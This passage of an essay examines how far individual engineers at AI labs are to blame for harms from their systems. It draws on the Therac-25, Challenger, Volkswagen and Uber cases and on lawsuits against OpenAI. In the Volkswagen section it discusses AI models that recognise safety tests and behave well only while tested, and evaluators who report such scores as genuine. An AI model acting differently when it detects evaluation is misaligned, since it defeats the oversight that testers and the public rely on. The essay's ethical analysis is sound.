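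Unlike the engineer, the driver can see the cyclist. According to the encyclopedia, the designers of an automated decision system rarely see the people it affects, and the effects may come years later. This distance can weaken an engineer's sense of responsibility and make it harder for her to grasp what she is doing. It plausibly explains why a decent person might be careless, but it does less to excuse her, because she knows about it and can partly make up for it by reading complaints and incident reports.

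Those reports also let a lab learn about defects that no user can see. When the hospital physicist in Tyler asked the maker of the Therac-25 about other overdoses, its staff said they knew of none, although other hospitals had already reported injuries. Each hospital knew about its own accident, but only the manufacturer could see the pattern. An engineer who can read such reports has less excuse than any user. If her employer withholds them, her position is closer to the physicist's, and she may have to work as hard as he did to find out anything.

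A lab can also withdraw a product from everybody at once, as OpenAI did when it removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, 21 months after launching it. An individual engineer has only a small part of this power, but a user has none. A driver who distrusts her brakes, for example, can take only her own car off the road.

An engineer who makes an honest misjudgement where nobody has set a standard deserves less blame than somebody who breaks a clear rule. Drivers have speed limits, licence tests and inspections, but there is no accepted figure for how many dangerous requests an AI filter may miss. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists among unsettled legal questions whether a chatbot is a product or a service and whether courts can apply the usual tests for defective design to language models. The lack of outside standards doesn't excuse an engineer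 who skips a check that her own lab requires, as the filter engineer did with the list of wordings on a Friday night.

### Other people's choices

When a driver's mistake injures a cyclist, usually nobody else's decision comes in between, whereas the faulty filter led to the patient's death only because a criminal decided to attack a hospital. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that when a third person freely and deliberately does harm, the earlier act that gave him the opportunity normally doesn't count as its cause. Their view offers the engineer a defence, but Braham and van Hees would not accept it, because the filter still passes the NESS test.

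OpenAI has used a defence of this kind. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that the company asked a federal court in October to dismiss three suits over the Florida shooting, arguing that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information.

The defence has a well-known exception. In an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a client's house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. Although the thief acted freely, the court held the decorator liable, because the reason for locking a door is to keep thieves out. A filter against hacking has a similar purpose, so the engineer who builds it can't plead that the criminal who got past it acted freely. She can plead, as a locksmith could, that the filter was good and the criminal unusually determined. The pretraining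 researcher, whose job never included keeping criminals out, has a better claim to Hart and Honoré's defence.

The defence is also weaker when the user is not acting freely. A child, or an adult in a mental health crisis, may hurt themselves after talking to a chatbot without having made the free and informed choice that Hart and Honoré had in mind. An engineer who works on safeguards for such users can't treat those users' decisions like a criminal's.

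A court can go too far in blaming people at a company for what users do. In 2010 an Italian judge convicted three Google executives of breaking privacy law because students uploaded a video of themselves assaulting a disabled person. Critics said that nobody could realistically approve every upload, and an appeal court later overturned the convictions. The critics were right that the executives had no control over that video before it appeared. It would have been fairer to ask what the company did about complaints, since the video stayed up for two months.

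### When the engineer is a user herself

The comparison with users works best when an engineer is using AI to do her own job. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. The figure is the company's own, and it doesn't measure Claude's share of the decisions, since people still chose much of what to build. But an engineer who works this way may approve more code than she could read carefully.

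Engineers rarely read what a compiler produces when it translates a program into instructions for the machine. They can trust it because compilers follow fixed rules and the common compilers have been in use for decades. AI-written code can look right and be wrong in a different way each time, so engineers have less reason to trust it without checking.

Automated checks help, but they can put the engineer in the Therac-25 operator's position. Suppose AI tools write 1,000 changes a week for her team, and five contain a serious flaw. An automated reviewer catches four of the five but also raises false alarms about 10% of the sound changes. She gets about 104 alarms a week, of which four are real. After a month of investigating mostly false alarms, she will be tempted to dismiss them without checking.

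The engineer has options that the operator never had. If her team can cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, she will get about 14 alarms a week, and more than a quarter of them will be real. The team can also merge fewer changes or require two people to read any change that affects a safeguard. An engineer who keeps clicking through unreliable alarms that she could have fixed is more to blame than the operator was. If her managers have refused her the time to fix them, the two cases are much closer, and most of the blame belongs to the managers.

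### The moral crumple zone

If an AI-written change quietly disables a safeguard, the engineer who clicked "approve" will be the easiest person to blame, because her name is on the change and she was the last human to look at it. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone applies to cases like this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company that made it. Elish's examples include the 2009 Air France crash, in which an automated system handed control back to the pilots during a crisis.

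In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside a marked crossing, that the company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving, and that it supervised its safety drivers poorly. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

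Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and according to investigators she didn't, so she was partly to blame. But people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and Uber had stopped putting a second person in the car. The engineers who left jaywalkers out of the software faced no charges. They had made that decision weeks or months earlier, in a quiet office, and it affected every test drive.

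Being further from the machine protected those engineers, but company staff can also end up in the crumple zone. The encyclopedia gives the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, as a recent example of the problem of many hands. The causes it lists include design errors, poor training and the company's culture. US prosecutors charged only one individual, the Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner, whom they accused of misleading regulators about the flight-control software. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about an important change to it, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

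It is fair to judge an engineer who approves AI-written code by how much control she had over the approval. If she had four minutes per change and no power to ask for more, her approval was mostly a formality, and whoever designed the process knew or should have known that. She has less reason to complain if she had an afternoon for the review and spent it on something else.

### The engineers who objected to the *Challenger* launch

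Engineers at other companies are a closer comparison than users, because they also make things that many people will use or depend on. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Forecasters expected a freezing night in Florida, and the engineers thought the cold could stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned his managers six months earlier that a failed seal could destroy a shuttle.

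NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers asked to discuss it privately. In that discussion, a senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and the company recommended a launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's most senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so another manager signed it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people on board died.

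The engineers used their control over what they said well, but they had no control over the outcome. McDonald's refusal is the clearest example, because somebody else signed within minutes and the launch went ahead. He had still done nothing blameworthy. Bob Ebeling, another of the engineers, blamed himself for three decades even though he had argued against the launch, but feeling guilty didn't make him blameworthy.

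The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster found that the NASA officials who gave final approval did not know engineers had opposed the launch. If an engineer at an AI lab tells only her manager about an objection, it may also never reach the people who approve the release. This is one reason to put the objection in the document they will read.

The engineers' knowledge was less complete than popular accounts suggest. They had seen the worst seal damage after the coldest launch but also some after a warm one, and they couldn't say how likely a disaster was. Edward Tufte, who writes on the display of data, later criticised them for leaving the flights with no damage off their charts. Boisjoly and several co-authors replied that Tufte had misunderstood both the argument and the data the engineers had. In 1989 three statisticians used the records of all the earlier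 flights to estimate the chance of a catastrophic joint failure. They put it at at least 13% at 31°F (about –1°C) and about 2% at 60°F.

The evidence for a stronger warning existed, but the Challenger engineers had only an afternoon to assemble it. NASA normally expected its contractors to show that a launch was safe, but that night the engineers felt they had to prove it was unsafe. The testers who told OpenAI that GPT-4o felt "slightly off" may have faced the same difficulty. In both cases, people had doubts they couldn't measure, while those who wanted to go ahead could point to a schedule or good scores. It is hardly fair to blame someone for a vague warning if her employer will accept only a precise one and hasn't given her time to produce it.

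The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that one cause of the Challenger disaster had developed over years. NASA and Thiokol had seen damaged O-rings on several flights, and each time the shuttle came home safely they became more willing to treat the damage as normal, which she called the "normalization of deviance". The Therac-25 operator got used to error messages in much the same way, but the people at NASA and Thiokol were experts who could have redesigned the joint or stopped flying. An AI engineer who repeatedly sees a model misbehave in tests without causing harm could make the same mistake, and has some of the same power to correct it.

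A model release differs from the *Challenger* launch in ways that both help and hurt an engineer's defence. Thiokol's engineers had a specific worry, that one part might fail in that morning's cold, and they could propose waiting for a warmer day. An AI engineer's worry is seldom that specific, so she has more excuse for missing the danger and will find it harder to persuade anyone. But unlike a shuttle launch, a model release can start small. A lab can release a model to a few hundred customers, watch what happens and withdraw it if necessary, so even an engineer with a vague worry can ask for a limited release. Executives who refuse that request have less excuse than NASA's officials, who had to choose between launching and waiting.

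### The Volkswagen engineer

The engineer James Liang helped develop a diesel engine for Volkswagen's American cars. When he and his colleagues realised that it couldn't meet US limits on nitrogen oxides and still appeal to customers, they used software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Liang pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2016. The next year, a federal judge in Detroit sentenced him to 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine, more than prosecutors had asked for.

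Liang was not a senior executive, and his lawyer presented him as having acted out of misguided loyalty to his employer. Loyalty may explain what he did, but he still had control over his actions. The fraud went on for years, so he had many chances to stop, and he knew what the software was for. He didn't need to foresee who would breathe the extra pollution to be responsible, and the deception was wrong even if nobody fell ill.

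Volkswagen's executives were quick to blame engineers like Liang. Michael Horn, who ran the company's American business, told Congress in October 2015 that "a couple of software engineers" were behind the software. Courts have since convicted several managers, including Oliver Schmidt, who received a seven-year sentence in the United States. Horn's account was too narrow, but the managers' guilt does not make Liang innocent. His case shows that a person can be in a moral crumple zone and also be guilty.

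An AI engineer would be in Liang's position if she trained a model to recognise safety tests and behave well only during them. Her knowledge and control would be as complete as his, and she could not defend herself by saying that her manager wanted it or that a hundred colleagues had worked on the same model.

But leading models can already distinguish many tests from real use, as Needham and colleagues found, and no engineer has to build in that ability deliberately. A model might therefore do what Volkswagen's cars did without any engineer like Liang to blame. Some of the responsibility may fall into the responsibility gap, and the rest depends on what people did once they noticed the behavior. An evaluator who knows that a model behaves better when it detects a test, but reports its scores as if it didn't, has come much closer to what Liang did than the people who trained the model did.

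### *Raine v. OpenAI*

At least one family has tried to hold individual employees of a frontier lab responsible in court. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025) in San Francisco that August. The defendants are OpenAI's companies, Sam Altman, ten unidentified investors, and ten unidentified employees, listed as "John Doe Employees 1-10".

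The parents describe these employees as current or former "executives, officers, managers, and engineers" who took part in, directed or authorised decisions to bypass safety testing and release GPT-4o too early, in May 2024. They allege that the ten compressed the testing, overrode advice to delay the launch, or gave suicide prevention a lower priority than features that kept users engaged. The complaint joins these allegations with "and/or" and doesn't connect any of the ten to a particular act.

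The difference between taking part and authorising may not matter much at this stage of a lawsuit, but it matters a great deal for blame. Both could fit the description, but an executive who cut the testing from weeks to days would have a lot to explain, while an engineer who ran the shortened tests as well as she could and reported that they were too short would have very little. The ten names are placeholders that the parents say they will replace when they learn who was involved, so their presence in the complaint is not evidence that any engineer did wrong.

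The parents later filed *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, which keeps the same wording about employees and adds allegations about ChatGPT's instructions. They say that five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced a rule against discussing self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation, and that it loosened its rules again in February 2025. If this is accurate, a few sentences written at OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responded to every user in distress, although whoever wrote them could not have known about Adam.

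The change may have had a decent purpose. A flat refusal can leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to, and by the parents' own account, OpenAI also told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. Whether the person who wrote the change was to blame would depend on what she knew about the model's behavior in long conversations and whether anybody had tested the two instructions together.

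OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in a November 2025 filing that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. If correct, these facts make it harder to show how much ChatGPT contributed, but they don't rule out a contribution, because a product can worsen an existing danger.

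The case is still unresolved. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate it with 11 similar suits and paused them all until a trial judge took over (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the petition, and Adam's father opposed it. The Judicial Council of California then placed the cases in San Francisco (Tech Justice Law Project, *Case Update*). The families were still fighting them there on 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026).

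Few of the related suits are against ordinary employees. Besides the Raines' case, the petition covered seven others, whose captions name only OpenAI's companies and Altman. An earlier suit against Character.AI, another chatbot company, named its co-founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had built the technology and run the business. One federal case, over a man who killed his mother and himself, does include "certain employees" of OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reports that a judge let it proceed in April, but he was deciding whether a similar state suit should displace it, not whether any employee was at fault.

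The Raines' case could also end without an answer about the ten employees. Two of the parents' claims rely on strict product liability, which doesn't require proof that anyone was careless. A settlement could compensate the family without revealing who shortened the tests, if anyone did, or who argued against it.
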